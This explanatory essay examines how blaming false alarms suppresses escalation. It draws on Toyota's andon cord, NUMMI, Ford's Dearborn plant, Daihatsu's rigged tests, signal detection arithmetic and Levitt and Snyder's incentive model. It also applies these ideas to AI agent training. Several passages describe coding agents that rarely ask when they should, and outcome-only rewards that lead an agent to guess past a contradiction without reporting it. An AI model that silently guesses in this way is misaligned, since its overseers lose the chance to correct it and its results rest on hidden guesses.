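# How penalizing false alarms ends escalation, in organizations and in agent training

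## Alarms, false alarms and who pays for them

Escalation means stopping or pausing work to pass a problem to someone with more authority or information. A worker on a car assembly line tightens a bolt and is unsure whether the thread has caught. She can call her team leader, which may hold up the line, or she can let the car move on. An AI coding agent writing a small part of a larger program finds that one requirement gives administrators a special privilege, while guidance elsewhere in the project denies it to them. The agent can ask, or it can pick one of the two and carry on. If people got in trouble for earlier stops that proved unnecessary, the argument goes, the worker will want to be surer before she makes the next one, and in time the calls may cease even though workers can still make them. It is harder to say whether anything similar happens to the agent.

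The puzzle about administrators comes from *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), a test that plants three to five obstacles in each of 300 programming and database tasks. Some obstacles are missing values, some are ambiguous requests, and 22% are pairs of statements that contradict each other. The agents in the test worked alone, while the agent in the example works under another agent, but both face the same problem. The paper uses "selective escalation" to mean the skill of recognizing, partway through a task, that exploring or inferring won't fill a gap in what the agent knows, and then taking it to someone who knows more.

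### The channel and who is at the other end

An escalation channel is an agreed way to raise a problem, such as a hotline, a tool that lets an agent ask a human a question, or Toyota's andon cord, which workers pull to call for help and can use to stop the line. Trinh and colleagues point out that coding agents already have such channels. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, has a tool for questioning the user, and its competitors Codex and Cursor have interactive modes. But they complain that the agents rarely use these channels at the right time. Abstention is similar to escalation but simpler. A model that only answers questions abstains when it says that it does not know or that the question has no answer.

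Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes agents as large language models that use tools autonomously in a loop. The model searches, runs a program or edits a file, reads the result and decides what to do next. In Anthropic's system, a lead agent (the orchestrator) plans the work, gives parts of it to several other agents (subagents) that search in parallel, and combines what they find.

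A subagent knows less about the job than its position might suggest. According to Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, it has its own context window (the text a model can take into account at one time), starts without the history of the main conversation, and returns only its result. The orchestrator receives the subagent's final message and may summarize it in its reply to the user, as described in Anthropic's developer manual *Subagents in the SDK*. A subagent's doubts therefore ordinarily go first to another piece of software, unlike the worker's, which go to a team leader a few metres away.

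### Four outcomes

When deciding whether to escalate, neither the worker nor the agent can tell for certain whether the problem is real. Psychologists' standard way of describing such choices is signal detection theory, which grew out of the study of the senses. In *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015) explain that the central difficulty is that the same evidence can come from either of two states of the world. A slight give in the wrench may mean a crossed thread, or it may mean nothing. Two possible states and two possible responses make four outcomes, which Lynn and colleagues call a correct detection, a false alarm, a missed detection and a correct rejection.

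| Outcome | On the assembly line | Cost to the organization and those it serves | Cost to the person who called or kept quiet | Cost to the person interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justified alarm | The bolt is loose and the worker calls | Lost production time, usually less than the defect would have cost | The effort of calling, and any resentment at bad news | Time, well spent |
| False alarm | The bolt is sound and the worker calls | Lost production time, with no defect caught | The effort of calling, and any blame | Time, with little to show for it |
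| Miss | The bolt is loose and the worker keeps quiet | The defect, its repair, possibly an injury | Often none, unless someone traces the defect back | None at the time |
| Correct silence | The bolt is sound and the worker keeps quiet | None | None | None |

The alarm threshold is how probable a problem must seem before a person or agent escalates. The corresponding term in signal detection theory is the criterion. *Beyond detection rate*, a primer on the theory for research on sustained attention, says that an observer reports a signal when the evidence exceeds the criterion. A worker who escalates when she sees a one-in-five chance that a bolt is bad has a lower threshold than a colleague who waits until the chance is one in two. If they have the same wrench and the same eyesight, she will raise more false alarms than he does and miss fewer bad bolts. To reduce both errors, she would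 need better evidence, such as a reading from a torque gauge. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

Suppose the worker judges odds well and calls whenever she thinks there is at least a one-in-five chance that a bolt is faulty. When she puts the chance at exactly one in five, four in five of her calls will be false alarms, and she will have made no mistake in any of them. A false alarm therefore doesn't show that the decision to call was wrong, though a supervisor who sees only the stopped line and the sound bolt may well think it does.

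Lynn and colleagues separate the outcome from its payoff, the benefit or harm that follows. The bolt's condition determines whether the worker was right, but the plant largely decides what happens to the worker afterward. The table shows why the plant's choice could go badly wrong. A miss does the most harm to the firm, the driver or the next shift, and the person who kept quiet may never hear of it, whereas the person who raised a false alarm is standing right there.

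Research on "voice", the management literature's word for speaking up at work, describes a similar split. *Reciprocal exchange orientation to organization, challenge stressor and construal level* describes voice as helping the organization function while the employee makes the effort and takes the risk, because pointing out a fault implies criticism of whoever is responsible for it. It cites an earlier study in which people who spoke up became more likely to be bullied, but it also lists benefits for the speaker, including social status. In hospitals, the greatest harm from staff silence can fall on patients. The review *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals* notes that junior doctors and nurses are well placed to see early signs of unsafe care.

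The fourth column fits AI agents less well, because a subagent has no bonus to lose and no colleagues to embarrass. Its closest equivalent to a personal penalty is a lower score in training.

### Punishment, missing reward and real cost

Three different things can make escalation unattractive, and everyday talk of "discouraging people from speaking up" runs them together.

A punishment is an unwelcome consequence that someone chooses to attach to a false alarm, such as a reprimand, a note in the worker's file, or points off an agent's score. That person could also drop it at any time.

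A justified alarm can go unrewarded. A worker reports a bolt that really is loose and gets no thanks, no change to the faulty wrench, and perhaps not even a visit from a team leader. This is common in healthcare. According to *An integrative systematic review of employee silence and voice in healthcare*, inquiries into failures of care have found that organizations frequently did not act on staff concerns until disaster struck. *I feel I have no voice*, a study of hospital doctors in Ireland, uses organizational researchers' terms for the two kinds of silence that result. In acquiescent silence, people would like to speak but do not expect it to change anything, while in quiescent or defensive silence they hold back because of the likely consequences for themselves. A manager who counts calls cannot tell the two apart, since neither produces a call. They need different remedies, because an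 amnesty for false alarms offers little to a doctor who does not fear blame but expects no reply.

Even in a plant with no blame and generous thanks, an interruption would still stop the line, and somebody would have to walk over and look. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) separates the costs of interruption in a mathematical model of several agents that share one human. The model includes a cost for notifying the person, a cost for the time the person spends answering, and a cost for every period in which a task remains unfinished, which is larger for urgent tasks. An agent can also search old records for the answer, which uses computing resources and may fail. If the search succeeds before the person gets to the question, the agent withdraws the question, which then incurs only the notification cost.

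Wang and colleagues give the example of two Codex agents working for one person. One is building a sales report and asks which time zone defines a business day. The other is building a checkout and asks whether a customer may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Both stop work until they get an answer. If the first agent could have found the time zone in its own files, its question is a false alarm, and it may delay an answer to the coupon question, which only the human can settle. The table does not count this delay to the other agent's task. The model shows how such costs interact but not how large they are, because Wang and colleagues chose the cost figures as inputs.

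Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, try to measure the burden. They count one unit for every optional question an agent asks, up to one more if the question is hard to read, and up to one more if it was not worth asking. A second language model judges each question from its text and the conversation so far, without seeing the user's reply or the final result. A sensible question therefore adds little beyond the first unit, even if the answer changed nothing. When Zhang and colleagues limited eight models to between one and three questions per customer-service task, the burden fell by 36–73%, and the agents kept 86–94% of the task reward they had earned with no limit. Many of the questions had evidently contributed little to the reward. The burden is an estimate, however, because language models played the users. Human annotators compared pairs of conversations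 with equally many questions, and when they had a preference about which took more effort, it matched the estimate 75% of the time.

Over-asking means escalating so often that the burden on the people asked outweighs the benefit. Trinh and colleagues guard against it with a score that combines the share of obstacles an agent resolves with the share of its questions that were relevant. An agent that resolves four out of five obstacles by asking fifty questions scores 14.5%.

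Whether I would call such a deduction a punishment depends partly on its size. A deduction that matches the time a question takes from somebody is closer to a way of accounting for that time, and an agent that asks less because of it may be asking about the right amount. A much larger deduction discourages questions that were worth asking. Similarly, a factory team leader who arrives out of breath and short-tempered has not, strictly speaking, punished the worker, but the worker may remember it as a reprimand.

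### What "extinction" means

Extinction here means that escalation by workers or agents declines towards zero because of its consequences. The term comes from the psychology of conditioning, where it covers only the decline of a learned behaviour because its reward has stopped, and punishment is a separate process.

*Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment* (Marchant, Campbell and colleagues, 2018) reviews experiments that distinguish extinction from punishment. Rats first learn to press a lever for a drug such as alcohol or cocaine. In an extinction experiment, the drug then stops coming, and the rats learn that pressing leads to nothing. In a punishment experiment, the drug keeps coming, but some presses also bring an electric shock to the feet. Rats press less in both cases. Shocks given at random, rather than in response to presses, did not change alcohol use. After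 either extinction or punishment, rats started pressing again when they were returned to the surroundings where they had first learned to press, so they had not simply forgotten.

The distinction between extinction and punishment also applies to car workers, though experiments on rats given cocaine are weak evidence about how those workers behave. Psychologists would call it extinction if nobody responds when a worker pulls the cord, and punishment if someone responds with a reprimand. In the wider sense of "extinction", both channels are extinct if workers stop pulling the cord.

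### Where training comes in

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it try actions and making those that score higher more likely. With an outcome-only reward, the score depends solely on whether the final result passes a check, such as a set of software tests. Benchmarks commonly score the same way, and Trinh and colleagues object that an agent that guesses a missing requirement correctly by luck does as well as one that asked to be certain. An agent that stops with its question unanswered delivers no program, so it passes no tests.

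A script can also keep an agent from stopping, without any training. Anthropic describes one for Claude Code that runs the tests whenever the agent tries to end its turn and sends it back to work if they fail, with a safeguard against an endless loop. The script affects only the session in which it runs, while reinforcement learning changes the model, so any habit learned in training carries over to the next job.

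Under an outcome-only reward, an agent that stops to report the contradiction about administrators scores zero. So does an agent that guesses wrong, but guessing at least offers a chance of full marks. The reward includes no explicit punishment, yet a zero may work much like a penalty if the training procedure compares it with successful attempts. Does training that rewards only finished tasks affect agents the way blame affects people?

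## Toyota's line-stop cord and the plants where stopping carried blame

The best-known evidence on blame and escalation comes from car plants. Toyota's workers have long been able to escalate a problem by pulling the andon cord. When Ford installed one at a new plant, its workers hardly used it. The usual explanation is that Toyota's managers welcome a pull and that Ford's workers had reason to think their own managers would not. That may well be right, but the plants also differed in pay, job security and much else.

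### From the pull to the stop

Toyota described the procedure in an April 1992 booklet, quoted by management consultant Mark Graban in Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line*. A worker anywhere on the line who notices an abnormality pulls an overhead rope or presses a button. A numbered lamp lights up on a large signboard, the andon (Japanese for lantern), and the supervisor rushes to the station with that number to help. Such systems typically also sound a tone, Graban notes in Lean Blog's *2,000 vs. 2*. The line keeps moving until it reaches the next "fixed position", the point where one complete job ends.

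Often the line does not stop at all after a worker pulls the cord. For *The 'Learning Bureaucracy'*, Adler (1992) interviewed managers, union officials and workers at NUMMI (New United Motor Manufacturing, Inc.), a joint venture of General Motors and Toyota in Fremont, California. Gary Convis, its vice president for manufacturing, told him that the team leader comes over after a pull. If the worker and the team leader can solve the problem quickly, or deal with it later off the line, they pull the cord again. This cancels the stop if they do so before the next vehicle is due in the team's space.

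Team leaders have to respond quickly. In *How to Change a Culture*, Shook (2010) puts the job cycle, the time a worker has for each car, at around a minute. Shook, whom Toyota hired in 1983, helped develop the training for NUMMI's American employees. Suppose a worker has 60 seconds to fit a seat belt and notices after 20 that a bolt won't go in straight. She pulls the cord, and her team leader has 40 seconds to reach her and help. If they get the bolt in by the 55th second, one of them pulls the cord again and the line never stops. If they can't because the thread is stripped, the line stops at the 60th second, when workers at the other stations have finished their own jobs. In the booklet, Toyota says the delay allows time for a repair and keeps the workstations in step when the line does stop.

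The delay also explains an apparent contradiction in Toyota's publicity. Toyota UK says in an online article that every worker may stop production, but a reader's comment below it quotes the Kentucky plant's website, which describes andon as an alert system and not a line stop. Workers can stop the line, but they pull the cord to ask for help.

This means most pulls lose little production. Convis estimated about 100 pulls a day on NUMMI's final assembly line and about 30 minutes of stoppage per shift. With two shifts, that averages 36 seconds of lost production per pull, and many pulls lose none. A worker with a slight doubt about a bolt might let the car go if calling meant stopping the factory, but she can reasonably call if it takes only half a minute of a colleague's time. At roughly one car a minute, the stoppages still added up to about 30 lost cars per shift.

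Toyota also gives workers better evidence of a problem. At NUMMI, work teams defined each job down to single gestures, and everyone doing it had to follow the same sequence. A departure from that sequence is easier to recognize than a problem the worker only vaguely senses. Shook defines a problem as an abnormality that prevents the worker from completing the task, so the worker doesn't have to work out how dangerous a loose seat belt would be before calling for help.

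### What the team leader does on arrival

Toyota's booklet doesn't cover how the supervisor should treat the worker, and Graban argues that many companies copied the procedure and mistook it for the whole system. Unlike a missed defect, a pull immediately identifies the worker, because the lamp carries her station's number. Graban thinks the supervisor's response in the first ten seconds determines whether pulling earns a worker a good or a bad reputation, and that the hardest case is a worker who has just been wrong twice in a row. He describes a good team as one that treats a false alarm as a good catch.

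Graban offers no figures for this, and his is a consultant's account of what makes the cord work, not a Toyota instruction. Shook, who worked inside the company, describes a duty on the worker and a promise from management, and never mentions thanks for unnecessary pulls. When GM colleagues asked whether Toyota really meant to give "these workers" the right to stop the line, Toyota answered that it meant to give them the obligation. A worker who keeps quiet about a bad bolt has therefore failed at part of her job. In return, management promised that a team leader would come to help within the job cycle.

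NUMMI's supervisors and team leaders trained for two weeks or more at Toyota's Takaoka plant in Japan. When Shook's group asked them at the end what they would most like to take home, they always named solving problems without looking for someone to blame. Toyota's staff asked "why?" up to five times to find the cause of a fault. The trainees joked that they were used to the "five whos" back home. But the Takaoka trainers would loudly call out anyone who kept repeating the same mistake. A worker who pulls the cord for the third time because she has cross-threaded the same bolt might reasonably worry about how the trainers will react.

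A worker's immediate supervisor at Toyota has no power to hire or fire. The personnel department keeps that power, partly to protect workers from a capricious boss. So if a worker stops the line over a bolt that turns out to be sound, her supervisor may be annoyed but can't dismiss her. NUMMI's local managers weakened this arrangement somewhat by letting production supervisors take part in hiring interviews, against the advice of senior personnel managers in Japan.

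### Two thousand pulls and two

In a 2007 article, *The triumph of lean production*, which Graban quotes in Lean Blog, BBC News reported that workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord 2,000 times a week, while those at Ford's brand-new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled it twice a week. The BBC attributed Ford's figure to "generations of mistrust" between the shop floor and managers.

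The BBC's figures compare two plants rather than showing a fall at Ford from 2,000 pulls to two. Dearborn was new, so there had hardly been time for workers to pull the cord more often and then stop. Strictly speaking, a cord that workers never took up isn't a case of extinction, though they may have brought a habit of silence from older plants.

Weekly totals are also a poor measure of trust. NUMMI's 100 pulls a day make about 500 in a five-day week, a quarter of the Georgetown figure, though NUMMI also ran on Toyota's system and under Toyota's control. The gap doesn't necessarily mean that NUMMI's workers trusted their managers less. Convis was speaking only of final assembly, and the two plants may have built very different numbers of cars. Pulls per thousand vehicles would be more informative, as would the number of defects that inspectors found further down the line.

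Ford's workers at Dearborn pulled the cord only twice a week, but they may have reported defects in other ways, such as shouting to a colleague or marking the truck for repair at the end of the line. This seems more likely than Dearborn simply having fewer problems. Problems there would have to have been about a thousand times rarer than at Georgetown, which is hard to believe of a factory that had only just started up.

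A high count of cord pulls is also hard to interpret, because a plant that deliberately keeps little spare stock will give its workers more reasons to pull the cord, whatever they think of their managers. NUMMI kept very little stock beside the line, so a late delivery soon became a crisis. Critics among the workers told Adler that they ran out of parts two or three times a week.

Jeff Liker, co-author of *Toyota Culture*, told Graban more about Dearborn, and his account makes the BBC's explanation look incomplete. Ford had worked with former Toyota people for a couple of years before the plant opened. It had also created team leaders, who were trained in problem-solving and had no fixed station, so that someone could respond when a worker pulled the cord. Ford's finance department then told the plant that it would compare Dearborn's output and quality with those of Kentucky Truck, a Ford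 plant that built the same trucks without team leaders. If the team leaders did not prove their worth, Ford would abolish the role.

Every minute of stoppage at Dearborn would then have counted against the people whose job was to answer the cord. Liker does not draw that connection; he blames the older culture, including a seniority system that let workers bid for jobs or bump one another out of them, and the long history between management and the shop floor. He believes the plant's approach would have worked with more time and better conditions, but admits he can't prove it. It isn't clear what has happened since. In April 2026 Graban was still asking for information, in Lean Blog's *Did Ford's Andon Cord Problem Ever Get Fixed?* (2026).

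### Fremont before and after

General Motors closed its Fremont plant in 1982, and NUMMI began building cars there in late 1984 with Toyota's production system, including the cord. Shook reports that, with exactly the same workers, absenteeism fell from over 20% to 2%, and that in one year the plant's quality went from the worst in GM to the best. He calls the cord the best example of how the culture changed.

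Adler records that NUMMI hired 2,200 hourly workers over 20 months, about 85% of them from the old plant, which had laid off 5,700. So only about a third of the laid-off workers came back. They had passed a three-day assessment, and comparable union-wage jobs had almost disappeared from the San Francisco Bay Area, so they had good reasons to follow a new employer's rules, including a rule about pulling a cord.

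A great deal else changed as well, as these figures and terms from Adler's study show.

| | GM Fremont | NUMMI |
|---|---|---|
| Absenteeism | About 25% | 2.5% on average |
| Workers' formal grievances | Over 700 outstanding when the plant closed | About 30 filed in the first four years |
| Job classifications outside the skilled trades | Over 80 | One |
| Industrial engineers | 82 | None responsible for work methods; teams set their own |
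| Job security | 5,700 workers laid off at closure | No layoffs unless severe economic conditions threaten the company's survival, and management pay cuts among the steps to come first |

The promise about layoffs probably matters for escalation, because a worker who exposes a flaw in her job may help managers discover that they need fewer people to do it. In 1987, poor sales left NUMMI with 264 more workers than it needed. It put 100 of them on improvement projects and preparations for a new model, and used the rest of the surplus to rotate the workforce through training. Mark Hogan, the plant's comptroller, told Adler that workers offered ideas because they knew that doing so would not lead to anyone losing a job. Joel Smith, a regional official of the United Auto Workers, warned that visitors tended to pick out one part of the system and think it was the key.

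*'This American Life' on Auto Workers* (2015), published in the union activists' magazine Labor Notes, rejects the favourable account of NUMMI altogether. It argues that the plant taught American managers to cut jobs into smaller, less skilled and more stressful pieces. Adler heard similar complaints from some workers, who described teammates turning on one another under pressure. Such peer pressure could deter a worker from pulling the cord even if every manager welcomed the stop. Still, Adler found that even the critics generally favoured the system and objected mainly to flaws in how managers ran it.

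### The same cord with a different response

One of those complaints was about the cord. Bob Silva, a team leader and union official from a caucus critical of management, told Adler that the plant had at first told workers to pull it for any quality problem, but that they had lately come under pressure not to. Group leaders, the first layer of management, would run over and immediately pull the cord again to restart the line, and some left without finding out what was wrong. Silva guessed that senior managers were tracking who caused the stoppages and putting pressure on the group leaders.

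This is better evidence about managers' behaviour than the contrast between Georgetown and Dearborn, because the plant, the cord and most of the workers stayed the same while the response changed. But it comes from one man, who was a critic of management. He gave no count of pulls, so nobody can tell whether workers stopped reporting problems. Adler's later interviews suggested that the trouble had been temporary.

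The episode also casts doubt on one of the plant's measures of quality. Convis judged progress partly by the gradual fall in the number of cord pulls, but that number would also fall if group leaders discouraged pulls. To tell whether quality had improved or workers were just reporting fewer problems, a manager would need a separate check on the finished cars.

In early 1995, at a Detroit-area plant belonging to one of the three big American carmakers, Shook watched a worker fit the wrong part while a machine was out of action. The man noticed almost at once, but the car had already left his station. He had no cord and no team leader nearby. A red button about 30 paces away would have shut down the entire line immediately. A supervisor would then have come, and Shook thought the worker wouldn't have liked the "help" he got. The man did nothing, and Shook believes nobody else ever found out.

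Shook did not see a supervisor punish anyone, and the walk to the button might have been enough to put the man off without any fear of punishment. A single call at that plant stopped everybody's work, so even a kind supervisor in Detroit would have found most calls hard to justify. At Toyota, a call would have brought one team leader for half a minute, perhaps without stopping the line.

One of GM's early attempts to apply the lessons of NUMMI elsewhere, at its plant in Van Nuys, California, failed. Larry Spiegel, one of the managers GM sent there, blamed people who were convinced they didn't need to change. Workers didn't believe GM would carry out its threat to close the plant, according to his account in Lean Blog (2010). His account concerns Toyota's methods in general, so it is weak evidence of how Van Nuys's managers would have reacted to a worker pulling the cord. It does suggest that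 the shock of losing their jobs had made Fremont's workers unusually willing to try something new.

### Thanks or fast help?

Quick help gives workers a reason to pull the cord, even if nobody thanks them. A worker with a crooked bolt and 40 seconds left needs a second pair of hands. In the BBC's example from Georgetown, Laura Wilshire found a seat belt that would not screw in properly and pulled the cord, and five teammates gathered round and fixed it. Nobody in the account thanks her, and she doesn't seem to need thanks. She explained that the part mattered to the people who would buy the car.

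But a quick response isn't enough. Silva's group leaders came running, but they didn't attend to the problem, and workers learned from their haste only that management wanted the line moving. In Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, “Keep the Line Running” Is Still the Message* (2026), Graban treats attention to the problem as a separate step, describing an organization that learns from the abnormality instead of merely restarting production. Dearborn is weaker evidence for the same point. Ford had designed quick help into the plant and workers still hardly used the cord, but Liker doesn't say how well team leaders were answering pulls at the time of the BBC's count.

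Thanking a worker for pulling the cord probably matters most after a false alarm, when there is nothing to fix. If she has taken half a minute of her leader's time over a sound bolt, she has only his manner to judge by when she next has a doubt. This argument is reasonable, but no study of these plants tested it. A proper test would have to vary the leader's manner and the speed of help separately, while keeping the line and the terms of employment the same. Pay alone could affect how readily workers pull the cord. Michigan Public (2005) reported that one assembly worker at Toyota's Kentucky plant earned $70,000 a year, more than twice the area's average manufacturing wage. Someone with so much to lose might take great care to follow the rule about pulling the cord, or might hesitate to annoy a supervisor.

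### Where Toyota's practice ran out

Even within Toyota's group, employees did not always report bad news to their superiors. In December 2023 an independent committee reported on Daihatsu, a Toyota subsidiary that develops and builds small cars, some of which Toyota sells. Daihatsu had already admitted to rigging side-collision tests. According to Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023), the committee found irregularities in 174 further items, involving 64 models and three engines. Fortune (2023) reported that the earliest dated from 1989 and that the number rose from 2014 onwards.

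Makoto Kaiami, the lawyer who chaired the committee, said people at the manufacturing sites were under such pressure to deliver good results that they could not report problems up the chain of command (CarSifu, *Toyota vows reform after affiliate Daihatsu caught in safety scandal*). He summed up the attitude as "No failure can be forgiven" (AFP, *Toyota subsidiary to halt all shipments over rigged safety tests*). The committee also blamed an excessively tight and rigid development schedule and managers' lack of expertise (eNCA, *Toyota subsidiary to halt shipment of all models over rigged safety tests*). Few Daihatsu executives visited the sites where the work happened, according to GoAuto.

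Toyota's share of the responsibility is debatable. Kaiami said he did not hold Toyota responsible. Toyota acknowledged that it had been taking more and more models from other companies since 2013, and regretted that developing them might have burdened Daihatsu. It also said it had not known what was going on in Daihatsu's certification work. Although Toyota had built a factory system that alerts a supervisor to a crooked bolt within a minute, it missed falsified safety tests at its subsidiary for years.

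Hino, another Toyota affiliate, faked emissions data over about 20 years. The engineering institution IET reported that an investigative committee blamed an environment in which engineers felt unable to challenge their superiors and feared missing strict targets.

Neither case is evidence against the cord on the assembly line, because both involved engineers who were testing and certifying vehicles. An engineer whose crash test goes wrong can't expect a team leader to fix the problem before the next car arrives, and speaking up may delay the launch of a model for which her company has already set a date. Toyota's assembly lines had made stopping less disruptive by breaking it into half-minute requests for help, which is harder to do with a failed crash test. Daihatsu's president, Masahiro Inoue, launched a new organizational structure in March 2024. Toyota Times' *Daihatsu's Fresh Start*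 (2025) describes steady progress, but Toyota Times is Toyota's own outlet and reported the story at Inoue's request.

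## How a penalty raises the threshold for an alarm, and why the silence lasts

When a worker is blamed for false alarms, she has more to lose by raising a doubtful one, so a sensible worker waits until she is surer. Simple arithmetic shows how far the number of alarms may fall as a result. She also learns how her supervisor treats alarms mainly by raising them, so staying silent keeps her from finding out when the blame has stopped. This helps explain why the number of alarms may not recover afterward.

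### When a call is worth making

Take the worker with the doubtful bolt, and let p stand for the probability, in her judgement, that it is bad. A false alarm costs C_FA and a miss costs C_miss. To keep things simple, a justified alarm and a correct silence cost nothing. If she calls, she pays only if the bolt is sound, so her expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FA. If she keeps quiet, she pays only if it is bad, and her expected cost is p × C_miss. Calling is the cheaper choice when

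p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_FA

Adding p × C_FA to both sides and then dividing by the sum of the two costs gives the alarm threshold:

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. A forecaster deciding whether to issue a tornado warning could use the same rule with different costs.

Suppose a needless stop costs the firm 1 unit and a bad bolt that gets through costs it 50. The firm's threshold for an alarm is then a 1/51 chance that the bolt is bad, or about 2%, so it would want to hear about a bolt that is 97% likely to be fine.

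The worker, by contrast, loses 5 when she is blamed for a needless stop. She loses 20 if a miss is traced back to her, but that happens only one time in ten, so her expected loss from a miss is 2. Her threshold is 5/(5 + 2), or about 71%. If she thinks a bolt is as likely to be bad as sound, she loses 2.5 on average by calling and 1 by keeping quiet, so she keeps quiet. The firm then takes an expected loss of 25 to save an expected half a unit of lost production.

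### How many bad bolts get through

The damage from the higher threshold depends on how well the worker can tell bad bolts from sound ones. A standard model in signal detection theory treats her impression of each bolt as a number, x. For sound bolts, x follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For bad bolts, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is the same, so the two curves overlap. Suppose 5% of bolts are bad.

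The calculation is easier in odds. Before she feels anything unusual in the wrench, the odds that a bolt is bad are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Her impression multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a bad bolt gives that impression than a sound one does. For these two curves the ratio is e^(2x − 2), where x is her impression. The firm's threshold is odds of 1 to 50, which requires a ratio of 19/50, or 0.38, and so an impression of 0.52. The worker's threshold is odds of 5 to 2, which requires a ratio of 47.5 and an impression of 2.93. The share of each bell curve above a threshold is the share of that kind of bolt, bad or sound, that she reports.

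| Per 1,000 bolts, 50 of them bad | Worker uses the firm's threshold (2%) | Worker uses her own threshold (71%) |
|---|---|---|
| Impression she needs before calling | 0.52 | 2.93 |
| Bad bolts she reports | 93% (about 47) | 18% (about 9) |
| Sound bolts she reports | 30% (about 288) | 0.2% (about 2) |
| Share of her calls that prove justified | 14% | 85% |
| Total cost to the firm | about 460 | about 2,060 |
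| Total cost to her | about 1,450 | about 90 |

These numbers are invented, and the first column would mean a call for every third bolt, far more than the hundred or so pulls a day on NUMMI's entire final assembly line. But a manager could easily misread results like these. The worker who fears blame looks much better than the other because 85% of her calls are justified, yet she also lets about 41 bad bolts through, and her supervisor may never hear of them.

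She gains very little from using the cord. If she never called, all 50 bad bolts would get through, and her expected loss would be 100, only about 10 more than with her best threshold. Any small further annoyance, such as a sigh from the team leader after a justified call, could stop her from calling at all.

Moderate reforms would still leave her threshold well above the firm's. If the plant halved the blame for a false alarm to 2.5, her threshold would fall only to 56%, and she would report 28% of bad bolts. If it kept the blame but traced every miss to her, her threshold would fall to 20%, still ten times the firm's 2%. To match the firm's threshold by cutting blame alone, the plant would have to reduce it from 5 to 0.04, which is one-fiftieth of the penalty she expects from a miss and less than even mild irritation would impose.

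The calculation assumes that she cares only about herself, but many workers would also care about the driver, which would make a miss worse for them. If guilt over a bad bolt made a miss another 20 units worse for her, her threshold would be about 19% even with the blame in place.

### What it costs to reward bad news

A firm that loses a lot when employees stay silent could pay them for warnings. In *Is no news bad news?*, Levitt and Snyder (1997) work out what form that payment would have to take and why an employer might hesitate to offer it. In their model, an employee first chooses how hard to work on a project, and the employer can't see his choice. He then privately learns how likely the project is to succeed and reports this to the employer, truthfully or not. She can cancel the project or let it run. The employee's pay can't fall below a fixed minimum, so she can't make him pay for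 a failure.

The employer gains G if a project succeeds and loses B if it fails. If she could see everything, she would cancel whenever the probability of failure exceeded G/(G + B). This is the threshold rule again, because she forgoes G by cancelling a project that would have succeeded and loses B by running one that fails.

A manager can't see everything, so she has to reward the employee for honesty. In Levitt and Snyder's solution, he earns most if the project succeeds, least if he lets it run and it fails, and something in between if he gives warning and she cancels it. Suppose a success brings a bonus of 100 and she wants to cancel projects with less than a 30% chance of success. She should pay 30 for a warning. An employee whose project has a 20% chance expects 20 from saying nothing and 30 from speaking, so he speaks. At 50%, he carries on. If warnings earned nothing, he would carry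 on even at 1%, because a slim chance of a bonus is better than none. An AI agent rewarded only for outcomes faces a similar gamble.

The payment weakens the reason to work hard, because a lazy employee is more likely to end up with a hopeless project and can now collect 30 for saying so. Cancelling the project also means the employer never sees how it would have turned out, so she can't judge his effort by the result. To keep him working hard, she has to raise the bonus for success.

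For example, suppose a lazy employee's project is equally likely to have any chance of success between 0 and 100%. Hard work gives him the better of two such draws, which raises the average chance from a half to two-thirds, but he will work hard only if it earns him at least 1 extra unit of pay on average. If the employer never cancels a project, a success bonus of 6 is just enough, because hard work then raises his average bonus by 1. If she cancels projects with less than a 30% chance of success, the paper's formulas give a bonus of about 7.7 for success and 2.3 for a warning. She then pays about 5.2 in bonuses on average instead of 4, nearly a third more.

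The employer can therefore do better by promising in advance to let some projects run even though she expects them to lose money. If she can't bind herself to that promise, she may do better to give up early warnings, so an employer doesn't always gain from hearing more. Levitt and Snyder find one case in which honesty has no downside, when the employer uses the warning without interfering with the project. She might, for instance, license a rival technology as insurance. The employee has no reason to lie in this case, because the project still runs to its end and the result still reflects his effort.

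A team leader who straightens a bolt also removes some of the evidence of whether the worker was careless. But he doesn't cancel the car, and the plant can still check the rest of her work, so it should lose much less evidence. The worker is worse off in another way, because the team leader can look at the bolt and see that it was sound, whereas after a cancellation nobody can tell whether the alarm was false. The model therefore explains why bad news needs a reward, but leaves out the blame that follows a visible false alarm.

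Levitt and Snyder admit that they can't test the model directly, so they offer anecdotes. They note that a pilot has a strong reason to report a fault because she flies with the passengers. An airline that doubted its mechanics could send them on the flight too. Under the threshold rule, being on the plane increases the mechanic's own loss from a miss.

### The hot stove

So far the worker has known exactly how her supervisor will react. In practice she has to learn this, and her caution limits what she can learn. Mark Twain wrote in *Following the Equator* (1897), as reproduced by WIST Quotations, of a cat that sat on a hot stove lid and afterwards avoided cold ones as well. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called a bias of this kind the "hot stove effect". People repeat what has worked and drop what has gone badly, so they find out when they have overrated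 something, but not when they have underrated it and stopped trying it. They can therefore seem to dislike risk when they have only stopped collecting evidence.

Denrell (2020), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that the bias appears even if people only cut back rather than stop. In his example, a learner tries something whose payoff varies but averages zero. After two tries, he makes ten more if his average so far is positive, but only one more if it is negative. A learner who averages +1 after two tries can expect to finish at 1/6, because ten new results bring his average close to zero. One who averages −1 can expect to finish at −2/3, because a single new result changes his average much less. About 59% of all learners finish with a negative average, although each calculates his average correctly.

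Denrell also considers more careful learners, who give small samples less weight, as probability theory recommends. Their beliefs are right on average, but most of them are still too pessimistic, while a minority are too optimistic by a wider margin.

After a reprimand, a worker may stop calling altogether rather than just call less often. Suppose a supervisor answers four calls in five civilly and one in five, more or less at random, with blame, and that being blamed once is enough to silence a worker for good. Her chance of getting through ten calls without blame is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%, so about 89% of workers would be silent after ten occasions to call.

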